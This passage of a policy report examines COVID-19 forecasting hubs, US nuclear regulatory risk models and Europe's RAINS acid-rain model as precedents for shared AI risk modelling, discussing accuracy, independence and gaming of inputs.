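
In September 2021 the Hub limited its main ensemble forecasts to one week ahead for cases and 14 days ahead for hospital admissions, because longer forecasts had proved unreliable. On 22 December the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. Lopez and colleagues attribute the decision to the forecasts' repeated failures during surges. In the last set published, as Omicron spread, at every forecast horizon case counts in most places fell outside the 95% prediction intervals.

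The CDC could have widened the intervals instead, but very wide ones would have been of little use to officials. It kept publishing forecasts of deaths, which had a better record. Because the agency had scored the forecasts as they came in, it could drop the unreliable ones without abandoning the whole project.

### What officials did with the forecasts

Public communication is the best-documented use of the forecasts. The CDC published weekly summaries of them from April 2020, and its director occasionally cited them in briefings. The government also included case forecasts in its internal updates on the pandemic.

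The evidence that the forecasts helped vaccine trials is weaker. A trial gets an answer sooner if it recruits people in places where many are about to be infected, so county forecasts could help its organisers choose sites. Lopez and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the case study stated that the forecasts had informed site selection. The published version omits that sentence and changes "influence policies" to "potentially influence" them. The forecasts may still have informed site selection.

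*Behind the Model* goes further and credits short-term forecasts with guiding the timing of restrictions, the distribution of medical supplies, and hospitals' staffing and elective surgery. It names no hospital, state or date, so a reader can't check whether anyone would have acted differently without the forecasts. The Hub's data most clearly changed a decision at the CDC itself, which stopped publishing case forecasts.

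Officials wanted help with modelling. According to *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, state and local health departments had few modellers of their own when the pandemic began and improvised partnerships with universities. In a survey cited in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, 45 of 50 states and territories said that predictive modelling would be useful in the next emergency, though this figure doesn't show how many used it.

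Accuracy scores can't settle the question either. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) proposes a score that depends on the decision being made and requires the evaluator to set a threshold for usefulness. For example, an error of ten patients may not matter to a hospital with 50 spare beds but will matter to a full one. To set the threshold, the evaluator has to ask how somebody intends to use the forecast.

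### Scenarios for the months ahead

A separate group, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, began work in December 2020 on longer-range questions that four-week forecasts don't help answer, such as whether a government should offer vaccines to children. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 rounds of projections, most with four possible futures. The organisers chose two uncertainties and two values for each. For instance, vaccination might reach 70% or 80%, and a new variant might spread more or less easily. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each combination, from three months to a year ahead.

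Federal and state health officials helped choose the questions. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports that 11 of the 16 rounds covered vaccination, which governments could influence. Officials could estimate what a vaccination campaign might achieve by comparing the projections for high and low vaccination. The Forecast Hub could not provide this estimate because it asked for a single forecast of what would happen.

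The Scenario Modeling Hub also combined its models differently, trimming the extremes and then averaging probabilities instead of quantiles. Suppose one model's 95% interval is 90 to 110 deaths and another's is 290 to 310. Averaging the quantiles gives an interval of 190 to 210, a range to which both models give almost no probability. Averaging the probabilities, without trimming, gives an interval of about 92 to 308, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging probabilities seems better when models differ because they rest on different theories, as many AI forecasts do.

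The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated them. Omicron arrived while the organisers were preparing one round, which they never released. To judge the models fairly, Howerton and colleagues scored only the weeks and scenarios that had roughly come true, 31% of the total. In those, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, which was still overconfident but much better than the roughly 40% for a typical individual model. Nobody could score the scenarios that didn't happen, and conditional forecasts of AI risk have the same problem.

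Howerton and colleagues report that the projections informed national vaccine recommendations and planning for later surges. These claims are more specific than most made about the Forecast Hub, but they don't show what officials would have recommended without the projections.

### Who owned the forecasts

Each team kept its model and chose a licence for its forecasts. The Hub encouraged a licence that lets anyone reuse the forecasts, even commercially, as long as they credit the team. It did not store the teams' code and required only a short description of their methods. This made it easier for companies with proprietary models to join, but it later prevented Lopez and colleagues from working out why some models did better than others.

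Teams received public credit. The archive lists each model's contributors, and the paper describing the dataset has more than 200 authors, many of them from the forecasting teams. A publication and a visible ranking may be enough reason for an academic group to submit a forecast every Monday.

The CDC funded the Massachusetts laboratory and decided what appeared on the government's website. It set rules that used recent performance to limit how far ahead the published forecasts could go. But it could not hide a forecast it disliked, because the archive was public and anyone could rebuild the ensemble from it. The European Commission's AI Office has much more control over the forecasts it receives from developers, since few outsiders see them.

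The CDC's forecasting centre now coordinates the Hub, which focuses on hospital admissions. In February 2026, the CDC's ensemble page began to include forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19.

### Conditions that AI risk lacks

The Hub could learn quickly because outcomes arrived every week. A model that forecast deaths in 50 states, at four time horizons, for 79 weeks produced 15,800 forecasts that the Hub could score. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice typically has only four unresolved estimates at a time. An AI hub could ask for forecasts of more frequent events, such as test results for new models or monthly reports of cybercrime, though a good record on those would be much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes.

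All the teams started with the same public data, and everyone could score the forecasts against the same outcomes. States defined cases differently and revised their counts, and many infections went uncounted when people began testing at home, but no forecaster controlled the data. In AI, the developer often owns the most useful data and may also decide whether the predicted event has occurred.

The forecasters also had little to lose from any particular forecast. No team had to pay for a safeguard or delay a product if the ensemble predicted more deaths in Ohio. Teams mainly wanted a good score, so the scoring rule did not have to outweigh a financial interest in the result. Google, Microsoft and Meta could contribute on the same terms as a university, but they could not do so when forecasting how dangerous their own next models would be.

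An AI hub without the developers would avoid that conflict, but it would probably repeat the Hub's worst failure, which was missing the speed of each new wave. The Hub's forecasters worked from the same public data, and no one could have told them exactly when a wave would come. An AI developer, however, may already have the test results before a sudden jump in capabilities.

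## Reactor risk models kept by the US nuclear regulator and plant operators

Unlike the COVID-19 forecasters, the operator of a nuclear power plant has a stake in the result, because a high risk estimate can lead to extra inspections and enforcement. It also knows its plant better than anyone else. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own risk model of every operating reactor rather than relying on the operators' models or building joint ones with them. Each operator also keeps its own model, and the two sides have agreed on much of the method.

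### From a broken pipe to a core-damage frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates what can go wrong at a plant, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. Its most widely used result is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's core. Fuller assessments also estimate how often radioactivity would escape and how much harm it would do.

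An event tree starts with a fault and branches wherever a safety system can work or fail. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes one in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. The reactor shuts down, at least one of two emergency pumps has to replace the water, and another system then has to keep removing heat. If the reactor fails to shut down, analysts use a separate tree.

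Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, each pump fails 1% of the time, and heat removal fails one time in 10,000. The pipe then breaks and both pumps fail 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁷, times a year. The table adds the other path to core damage and shows two variations.

| | Pumps fail independently | Pumps share a weakness | One pump is already broken |
|---|---|---|---|
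| Both pumps fail | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A pump works but heat removal fails | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Core-damage frequency per year | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average time between accidents | 5 million years | 900,000 years | 100,000 years |

In the second column, the pumps share a power supply, so when one fails, the other also fails 10% of the time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and here it makes core damage more than five times as likely. Analysts estimate each pump's chance of failure with a fault tree, which lists the possible causes, such as a bad switch or a stuck valve. A full model adds up the chances of core damage from many initial faults.

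The NRC uses the same arithmetic to judge safety lapses. If inspectors found that one pump had been broken for six months, the lapse would have added about half the difference between the first and last columns, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC colour-codes lapses by significance: green for increases below 10⁻⁶, white for 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow for 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and red for anything higher.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

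The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the first large study of this kind in 1972. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The Commission's regulatory staff commented at length on the draft's calculations in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974). The NRC published the final Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. It announced in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

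Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In response, the NRC set up a review group in 1977, with members from universities, national laboratories, another government agency and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. The study had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt poorly with common-cause failures. It also did not account for plant staff's ability to improvise in an accident, which would have biased its estimates upward.

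The calculations were so hard to follow that peer reviewers struggled to check them. Policymakers mostly read the executive summary, which played down the uncertainty and the possible consequences of an accident. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One of the group, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than operating experience alone could prove.

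In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the study's summary (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC also no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. Its staff could no longer use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any decision, but they could still use them to compare designs or requirements if they took the criticisms into account. This distinction is sensible because the ranking would still be correct if every estimate were three times too low. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, televised the following week, called the withdrawal a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy.

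Ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a minor disturbance and became serious because coolant escaped through a stuck valve and the staff misread what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had identified such disturbances, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC gave these risks too little attention in its research and regulation. The study's estimate of total risk was unreliable, but the NRC could have used its ranking of accidents as a warning.

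The NRC expanded its use of risk assessment over the next two decades. It asked operators to examine their plants for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents, and they responded by building plant-specific models. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using risk assessment more widely. In 1999 it explained that its decisions would be "risk-informed" and not "risk-based", meaning that it would never decide a matter on a calculated number alone. Operators now submit risk results when they ask to change the terms of their licences. A new licensing rule lets designers use risk analyses to determine a plant's safety and security requirements, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

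### Two models of the same plant

The operators' models are usually more detailed than the NRC's and run on at least four software packages. The NRC's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models follow one set of conventions, so NRC analysts can quickly run the same study on many plants. Idaho National Laboratory maintains the SPAR models under contract.

In 2016 the NRC considered giving up the SPAR models to save money. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) describes two alternatives. One, which the operators preferred, was for them to send the NRC their results, but a committee of senior managers ruled this out because it would compromise the agency's independence. The other was for the NRC to run the operators' models itself. Its staff estimated that this would cost between $6.5 million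 and $16.9 million in 2019, compared with $5.4 million for SPAR, and would still cost slightly more than SPAR in 2025.

These estimates were rough, partly because operators were reluctant to share detailed costs and NRC staff had to work from public labour statistics. Operators and staff also worried that a leak of proprietary calculations could hurt an operator's competitive position. NRC managers thought they could solve that problem because the agency regularly handles such information. The Inspector General accepted that the obstacles were credible but criticised the NRC for not finishing the cost analysis or formally recording its decision.

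The two sets of models are not completely independent. The NRC benchmarks each SPAR model against the operator's and examines the differences, so an operator's mistake about its own plant could end up in both. Without benchmarking, though, the NRC might miss equipment that the operator knows about.

Both sides also follow common methods. Two engineering societies publish a standard for risk models, and outside experts review the operators' models against it. The NRC's research office and EPRI together wrote the standard method for estimating fire risk, which covers how often fires start and which equipment and cables they damage. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the NRC and EPRI have also worked on the technical questions that most affect both sets of models, such as what happens when a plant loses its outside power supply. An operator has a much clearer interest in the assumptions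 about a lapse that has already happened than in a general method it helps write, because it doesn't know which of its future lapses the method will make look better or worse.

### A cracked fuel pipe in South Carolina

On 2 November 2022, staff at the V.C. Summer plant found fuel leaking from an emergency diesel generator during a 24-hour test. They stopped the generator after six hours and found a crack almost halfway around a pipe. Similar pipes had cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020, and the operator, Dominion Energy, had replaced the parts each time without correcting the underlying weakness.

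The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023) estimates that the faulty generator raised the core-damage frequency by 2.92 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which gave the lapse a yellow rating, the second most serious. The NRC had given that rating only seven times since 2009, according to a count by Lochbaum cited by the American Nuclear Society. The NRC's analyst also varied some of the assumptions to test whether the rating would change.

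| Change to the NRC's analysis | Increase in core-damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
| None (best estimate) | 2.92 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No allowance for the hours the generator would have run before failing | 4.22 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Twice the chance that staff fail to connect a backup power line | 5.81 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No portable emergency equipment | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dominion's values for several important events | 3.60 × 10⁻⁵ |

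Dominion's values raised the estimate because Dominion was more pessimistic about the backup power line. This outweighed its lower figure for the chance that staff would fail to control a steam-driven pump after the batteries ran out, which was 1.6%, compared with the NRC's 30%. Dominion's own first estimate was close to the NRC's.

Dominion then commissioned a new analysis, which Carr (2023) sent to the NRC in *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation*. The consultants added portable generators and pumps that Dominion's model had left out, which the plant had acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident. They also inspected the turbine building and removed from the model fires that could not have reached the cables in question. Some of their assumptions were less favourable to Dominion than the NRC's. They assumed that the generator would have run for six hours rather than at least nine,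 and that the plant had been at risk for 169 days rather than 162. They concluded that the lapse was white.

In December the NRC (2023) agreed. Its best estimate of the increase in risk had to fall by about two thirds to reach white. In a press release, the NRC (2023) attributed the change to new information, including an analysis showing that the generator could run for six hours. The running time alone can't explain the change, because the NRC had already assumed a longer one. What the staff could do afterwards was probably more important. A reactor gives off less heat after six hours of cooling, and Dominion calculated that the staff would then have had 5.5 hours to get a portable pump working. In the main scenarios of the NRC's earlier estimate, the core could have been damaged before that equipment was ready, so including it had lowered the estimate by only 8%.

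The NRC published its own analysis and Dominion's, and let observers attend its meeting with Dominion. Outsiders can therefore see which assumptions changed and judge whether the NRC was right to accept the changes. Such exchanges may become rarer. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that NRC staff can now call an operator before issuing a preliminary finding and offer to go straight to a final one. An operator that accepts would presumably have less reason to submit a rival analysis.

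The NRC is also cutting direct inspection hours by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified the cut by citing the industry's high level of safety. The cut may leave the agency with less evidence of its own to put into its models.

### Criticisms of the numbers

A risk model can leave out the largest source of risk. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the Reactor Safety Study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In 2015, forty years after the study, the NRC was still developing SPAR modules for fires, high winds and earthquakes, according to an agency status report. At V.C. Summer, fires accounted for 96% of the increase in risk. Faults inside the plant's own systems, which every SPAR model already covered by then, added only 6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, so a model limited to those faults would have rated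 the lapse green.

Lewis and colleagues replied to this objection in general terms, arguing that no event tree can be complete, so analysts have to show with reasonable assurance that whatever they omitted contributes little to the risk. This is hard to show for an accident nobody has thought of, which is a good reason for the NRC to consider more than the risk estimate.

The risk estimates also look more precise than they are. The NRC gave its estimate for V.C. Summer to three significant figures, although doubling one uncertain probability of human error doubled the result. The colour ratings remove some of this false precision, because each of the middle two colours covers a tenfold range and the NRC checks whether other assumptions would change the colour. But an operator just above a boundary still has a strong incentive to find a small correction that would move the estimate below it.

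The most serious accusation is that analysts steer their results. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, quoted a 1975 memo in which an NRC adviser, Stephen Hanauer, wrote that "you can make probabilistic numbers prove anything". Lochbaum also compared the operators' and the NRC's estimates for ten yellow and red findings since 2000. The operators' estimates averaged 12.7% of the NRC's, and the closest was half the NRC's figure. For the ten most significant events of 1969 to 1979, the average had been 11.8%, so Lochbaum concluded that decades of better models and data had barely narrowed the gap.

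Lochbaum's figures suggest more progress than he acknowledges. The earlier average includes Three Mile Island, where both the industry and the NRC put the risk at 100% because the core had already melted. Without it, the industry's estimates averaged about 2% of the NRC's. His later cases also exaggerate the gap because they include only lapses that the NRC rated as serious. If an operator persuades the NRC to lower its estimate, as Dominion did, the case is left out of the comparison.

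NRC staff told the Inspector General that the differences come mostly from assumptions and inputs, not from the models themselves. Some people in the industry consider the SPAR models too pessimistic. Neither answer explains why the operators' estimates were lower in all ten of Lochbaum's later cases. The consultants' report for Dominion suggests one reason, since its stated scope included refinements "to reduce the calculated conditional increase in risk". Each refinement may have been correct, but analysts who look only for errors that overstate the risk will leave in place the errors that understate it, and their result will be too low even if nobody lies. The NRC's own model gives its staff a starting point that the operator did not choose, but they still have to look for errors that understate the risk, which the operator had no reason to find.

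### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI risk modellers, including SaferAI, cite nuclear safety as a precedent. The Reactor Safety Study supports their view that a flawed first model can be useful. It stated its assumptions clearly enough for critics to challenge them, and it ranked accidents better than it estimated their total risk. An AI regulator could use early models to rank which attacks to test for first, without claiming to know the yearly damage. Under the NRC's rule, these rankings would be useful only if the errors were similar across scenarios, which is doubtful when one scenario is ordinary fraud and another has never happened.

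The V.C. Summer case also shows why a second model is useful. If developers and the AI Office each modelled the same risk, they could use any disagreement to find assumptions to check, such as how often safeguards stop an attacker. The NRC has two resident inspectors at every plant and can compare its models with the operators'. The AI Office would need comparable access to developers' test results and usage records before it could do the same.

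Reactor risk models rely on failure records for known components. The NRC's model gave the V.C. Summer generator a 2.7% chance of failing while running, and that estimate could draw on the performance of similar generators at many plants. AI developers release new models every few months, and no one has comparable records of how often each step of an AI-assisted attack fails. Unlike reactor components, attackers also change their methods when defences improve.

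A nuclear plant also has clear boundaries. Dominion's consultants could walk through the turbine building and check which cables a fire would reach. Harm from an AI model may occur in thousands of organisations that neither the developer nor the regulator can inspect.

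## The air-pollution model shared by European governments

European governments with conflicting interests have negotiated pollution limits using a single shared model, whereas the US nuclear regulator and plant operators each keep their own risk model. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia from power stations, vehicles and farms dissolve in clouds. The wind carries these pollutants across borders, so a government that pays to clean up its power stations may mostly protect its neighbours' lakes and forests. In 1979, governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which left specific cuts to be negotiated later in separate protocols.

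In the first of these sulphur agreements, in 1985, countries promised to cut emissions by 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without an integrated model. For the second, signed in Oslo in 1994, they used RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), which the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria had been developing since 1983. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, attribute part of the model's acceptance to IIASA's neutrality. Scientific organisations from East and West funded the institute, and its researchers came from many countries, so delegates had little reason to suspect RAINS of favouring one nation.

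Hordijk and Amann both led work on the model. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) collects essays by other insiders. Its introduction concedes that the book may not be impartial, though the book includes criticism from environmental groups and the modellers themselves.

### From burning coal to the cheapest cuts

RAINS calculates each country's emissions from forecasts of its energy use and farming. It then uses a "blame matrix", which shows how much of each country's pollution falls on each square of a European grid. The matrix comes from EMEP, the Convention's monitoring programme.

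The model then compares the pollution falling on each square with the critical load, the highest yearly amount that is unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long term. Limestone soils neutralise acid and have high critical loads, while granite soils have low ones. Finally, RAINS estimates what each further cut would cost each country and searches for the cheapest combination that meets an environmental target. In simplified form, it minimises

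total cost = Σ Cᵢ(rᵢ), subject to Σ tᵢⱼ(Eᵢ − rᵢ) ≤ Dⱼ for every square j

where Eᵢ is country i's emissions, rᵢ is its cut, Cᵢ is the cost of that cut, tᵢⱼ is the share of its emissions that falls on square j, and Dⱼ is the most pollution the target allows there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A burns 50 million tonnes of coal a year and each tonne releases 20 kg of sulphur dioxide, a total of 1 million tonnes. Country B, which is downwind, emits 400,000 tonnes. A fifth of A's emissions and half of B's own fall on B, a total of 400,000 tonnes. A's soils can tolerate everything that falls on them, but B's ecosystems can tolerate only 200,000 tonnes. The two governments agree to cut this 200,000-tonne excess by 60%, so deposition in B must fall by 120,000 tonnes.

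Country A can remove sulphur dioxide for €300 a tonne. Country B has already cleaned up most of its power stations, so it can remove only another 40,000 tonnes at €500 a tonne, and any more costs €2,000 a tonne. A has to remove five tonnes to keep one tonne from landing on B, which costs €1,500. B has to remove only two, which costs €1,000 for the first 40,000 tonnes it removes and €4,000 after that. The cheapest plan is for B to remove the 40,000 tonnes at €500 each and for A to do the rest.

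| | Same percentage cut | Cheapest cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in A | 300,000 tonnes (30%) | 500,000 tonnes (50%) |
| Cut in B | 120,000 tonnes (30%) | 40,000 tonnes (10%) |
| Cost to A | €90 million | €150 million |
| Cost to B | €180 million | €20 million |
| Total cost | €270 million | €170 million |
| Deposition in B | 280,000 tonnes | 280,000 tonnes |

The cheapest plan saves €100 million overall but costs country A €60 million more than equal cuts would, although A's ecosystems gain nothing. Country B saves enough to compensate A, but the calculation doesn't determine whether B should. Hordijk and Amann acknowledge that uniform cuts appear fair and that unequal cuts can distort competition between countries. In practice, a country like A would get some benefit, such as less damage to its buildings.

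Countries differed in how much they depended on their neighbours to reduce acid pollution. An industry essay by Les White in *Clearing the Air* compares two grid squares. In the square on the Dutch-German border, Dutch emissions alone would have left 95% of ecosystems safe from acid by 2010, but pollution from other countries prevented this. In the square on the border between England and Wales, most of the acid came from the UK.

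### A model that delegates could question

Governments supplied data, chose the targets and decided which scenarios the modellers should run. Their delegates sent requests to the Convention's Task Force on Integrated Assessment Modelling, which first met in 1987. The Task Force ran the calculations and presented the results at the delegates' next meeting, where they usually prompted new requests. One of the first requests, in 1989, was to compare countries' existing plans with uniform cuts. Delegates went through more than 30 model runs before agreeing how ambitious the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol should be.

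Delegates could also use RAINS themselves. Hordijk and Amann report that officials with a few hours' training could usually find out within minutes what a new standard for power stations would do, or how to protect Bohemia's forest soils at the lowest cost. The Task Force admitted environmental groups and industry as well as government experts, and some of these groups prepared their own model runs. Several countries built national versions of the model.

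Until 1994, the delegates received results from three models: RAINS and two British-based ones, ASAM and CASM. Using several models was a common way of dealing with uncertainty. The modellers found that most of the differences between the results came from the input data. They agreed on common data and divided up the work, and RAINS became the main model for the next negotiations.

This saved effort, but a wrong estimate of a country's emissions could now enter every model, as an operator's mistake can in the nuclear models. But separate models are still useful for finding errors in the calculations, and the Task Force continued to compare some RAINS results with those of ASAM and national models.

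### How countries could gain from their own figures

In the example, A could avoid paying anything by exaggerating its costs. If it reported €900 a tonne instead of €300, keeping a tonne of pollution off B would appear to cost €4,500 by cutting emissions in A and at most €4,000 by cutting them in B. The model would assign all the cuts to B, which would have to remove 240,000 tonnes at a cost of €420 million.

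B could gain by exaggerating how sensitive its soils are. If it reported a critical load of 100,000 tonnes instead of 200,000, closing 60% of the gap would mean reducing deposition by 180,000 tonnes. A would have to cut 800,000 tonnes instead of 500,000 and pay another €90 million. B would get cleaner air and still pay only €20 million.

The delegates ran into a similar problem in 1992. They had invited each government to set a "target load" for its own territory, considering economic and political factors as well as ecological ones. There were no agreed guidelines, so the choices were fairly arbitrary, and a strict target in one country could force expensive cuts on others. Some governments did not submit a target. After seeing the model results, the delegates abandoned the idea.

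Common methods left less room for this kind of manipulation. Every country's costs had to follow the same formula, which spread the price of equipment over its technical lifetime at a 4% discount rate. EMEP calculated where the pollution went. The centre that produced the blame matrix was in Oslo, and Norway had an interest in showing that other countries were acidifying its lakes. But EMEP also measured pollution across Europe, and these measurements provided a check on the calculations.

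National experts followed a shared manual for critical loads. By 1991, only 14 countries had nominated a national centre for this work. If a country sent no data, a coordinating centre in the Netherlands used its own estimates, based on European records of soils, forests and weather. A government therefore could not keep its territory off the map by withholding data, and if it disliked the estimate, it had to send better data. AI regulators have no comparable default when a developer withholds a test result.

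IIASA later held review sessions with each country and put all the input data online, so country A's neighbours could ask why its filters cost three times as much as theirs. Review is less effective against small exaggerations. The modellers also wanted to stay close to national statistics, because officials trusted the results more when they recognised their own figures. Some governments didn't report the basic information at all. According to the essay on environmental organisations in *Clearing the Air*, several ignored repeated reminders about emissions data needed to check compliance with the Convention.

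### The 1994 sulphur protocol

The modellers found that no feasible set of controls could bring acid deposition below the critical loads everywhere in Europe. The Norwegian delegation suggested reducing the excess by the same percentage everywhere, and the final scenario set this at 60% for each grid square. Delegates had previously favoured a uniform 60% cut in emissions. Under the new target, a country whose pollution fell mostly on tolerant soils or at sea might have to do little, while another might have to cut its emissions by far more than 60%.

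Hordijk and Amann write that a scenario from 1992 became the basis of the protocol "with minor alterations". Under that scenario, the share of ecosystems receiving too much sulphur would fall from 30% in 1990 to 7%. A chapter they wrote with other modellers in *Clearing the Air* more cautiously describes the chosen scenario as a starting point for the final negotiations. Judging how closely governments followed RAINS would require comparing the cut it calculated for each country with the cut that country agreed to, including the deadline.

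The modellers estimate that the protocol saved several billion euros a year compared with uniform cuts that protected ecosystems equally well. That figure is a model result, because nobody observed the alternative. Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 60% in about 20 years, but the protocol was only one of the causes. In a chart, Hordijk and Amann attribute part of the reduction to changes in the energy supply, such as a switch to other fuels, which could have happened without an agreement.

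### The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol

The next agreement covered four pollutants and three problems: acidification, ground-level ozone, and eutrophication, in which nitrogen over-fertilises soils and water. Nitrogen oxides contribute to all three problems, ammonia to acidification and eutrophication, and sulphur dioxide only to acidification. A government that cut ammonia might therefore need to cut less sulphur dioxide to protect the same lake. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that the agreement could not have been negotiated without such a model.

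That may be true of the agreement's scope, since few delegates could have traced all these links by hand, but the model didn't necessarily determine the limits. RAINS calculated a ceiling for each country and pollutant, and the governments then negotiated. According to the essay on environmental organisations, the governments in effect set their own ceilings. Most wrote down what they expected to emit in 2010 under existing laws, and some ceilings were even higher, so countries could meet them without doing anything new.

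The EU's directive on national emission ceilings was based on the same technical and scientific information as the protocol, but it set slightly stricter limits for some EU countries. The same model can therefore support different agreements. Environmental groups had an interest in calling the protocol's ceilings weak, but the directive at least shows that some countries could accept stricter limits.

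IIASA's claims about its influence also need checking. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* lists the Convention itself among the agreements negotiated on the basis of RAINS, but governments adopted the Convention four years before IIASA began building the model. The institute's later role is clearer. It became the Convention's official modelling centre, and IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (LRTAP)* reports that negotiators used GAINS, the successor to RAINS, when they revised the Gothenburg Protocol in 2012.

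### Political choices inside the model

In the 1980s, the Convention's experts had hoped to compare the costs of cutting pollution with the benefits. The Task Force gradually narrowed the question to how to reach a given target most cheaply. *Separating Analysis from Politics* (Patt, 1999) finds that officials repeatedly explored cost-benefit analysis but made little use of the results. Patt argues that critical loads, which replaced it, involved many of the same uncertainties and political decisions. Officials still regarded critical loads as more reliable and less dependent on value judgments, and Patt thinks their desire for rapid action led them to overlook the problems.

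The choice of target shows what he means. In the example, each extra ten percentage points of gap closure would cost A another €30 million, and nobody can determine from soil science whether 50%, 60% or 70% is right. The modellers also had to decide what share of ecosystems a critical load should protect. An early map showed the deposition level at which 99% of forest soils would be protected, and later maps used 95%. Scientists can estimate the damage at each level, but accepting damage to 5% of ecosystems is a political choice.

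Some technical choices also affected who paid. In early versions, small, uncertain excesses in a few very sensitive places could largely determine the cuts calculated for all of Europe. The modellers redesigned RAINS before the Gothenburg negotiations, with good reason, because one doubtful soil estimate could have cost several countries a great deal of money. But the redesign also gave those places less weight, and a delegate from a country with many of them might have objected.

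RAINS searched for the cheapest option only among technical controls, such as equipment that removes sulphur from a power station's smoke. A policy that led people to drive less could change the energy forecast, but the search would not select it. A workshop in Saltsjöbaden, Sweden, in 2000 concluded that future strategies should also consider non-technical measures and climate policies.

The modellers worried that only a few experts understood RAINS in detail and that the Convention's emphasis on consensus could create a "closed shop" where people seldom heard dissent. They also admitted that doubts about a model's structure are harder to quantify than doubts about its inputs, and so may get less attention.

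A uniform 30% cut is also a political choice. It favours countries that can reduce emissions cheaply and whose soils need protection from domestic pollution. RAINS at least let delegates change an assumption and see who would pay, but they risked treating the target as another scientific result and no longer asking who had chosen it.

### What reviews of participatory modelling found

In *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations*, Hordijk (1995) distinguishes the assessment process from the model used in it. Nobody can tell from the air-pollution talks which mattered more, because governments had both. Nor does anyone know what they would have signed in 1994 without RAINS, though they agreed on uniform cuts in 1985 without a model.

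Research on participatory modelling covers many more cases. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) list seven parts of such a project, including setting goals, formulating the model, checking the data, applying the results to decisions and evaluating the outcome, and note that any one participant is unlikely to take part in all seven. In group model building, a form of participatory modelling, participants help describe how the parts of a problem affect one another, and a facilitator often turns their descriptions into a diagram or simulation.

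Researchers have studied group model building since 1988 and report that it improves agreement, insight, communication and commitment to the group's conclusions. These outcomes are relevant to a shared forecast, but a group can understand a problem better, agree about it and still be wrong. Its members' employers can also later reject a plan the group has committed to.

The evidence about decisions is much weaker. Estrada-Magbanua, Huang and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed the use of group model building in public health and healthcare in *Application of group model building in implementation research*. They found benefits for participants, including more community engagement and help in developing solutions. But they describe the method's effect on the adoption of policies and proven health measures as largely unstudied, and call for more rigorous evaluation. Researchers who study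 community health projects also measure success in different ways, which makes it hard to combine their findings.

A stronger study would assign similar groups at random to build a model or to discuss the same evidence without one, and follow their decisions for several years. Otherwise, the people who agree to spend days in a workshop may be those who were already willing to cooperate. Even good results from health projects might not apply to AI risk, because doctors and residents who want fewer overdoses have less reason to mislead each other than a developer and its regulator do.

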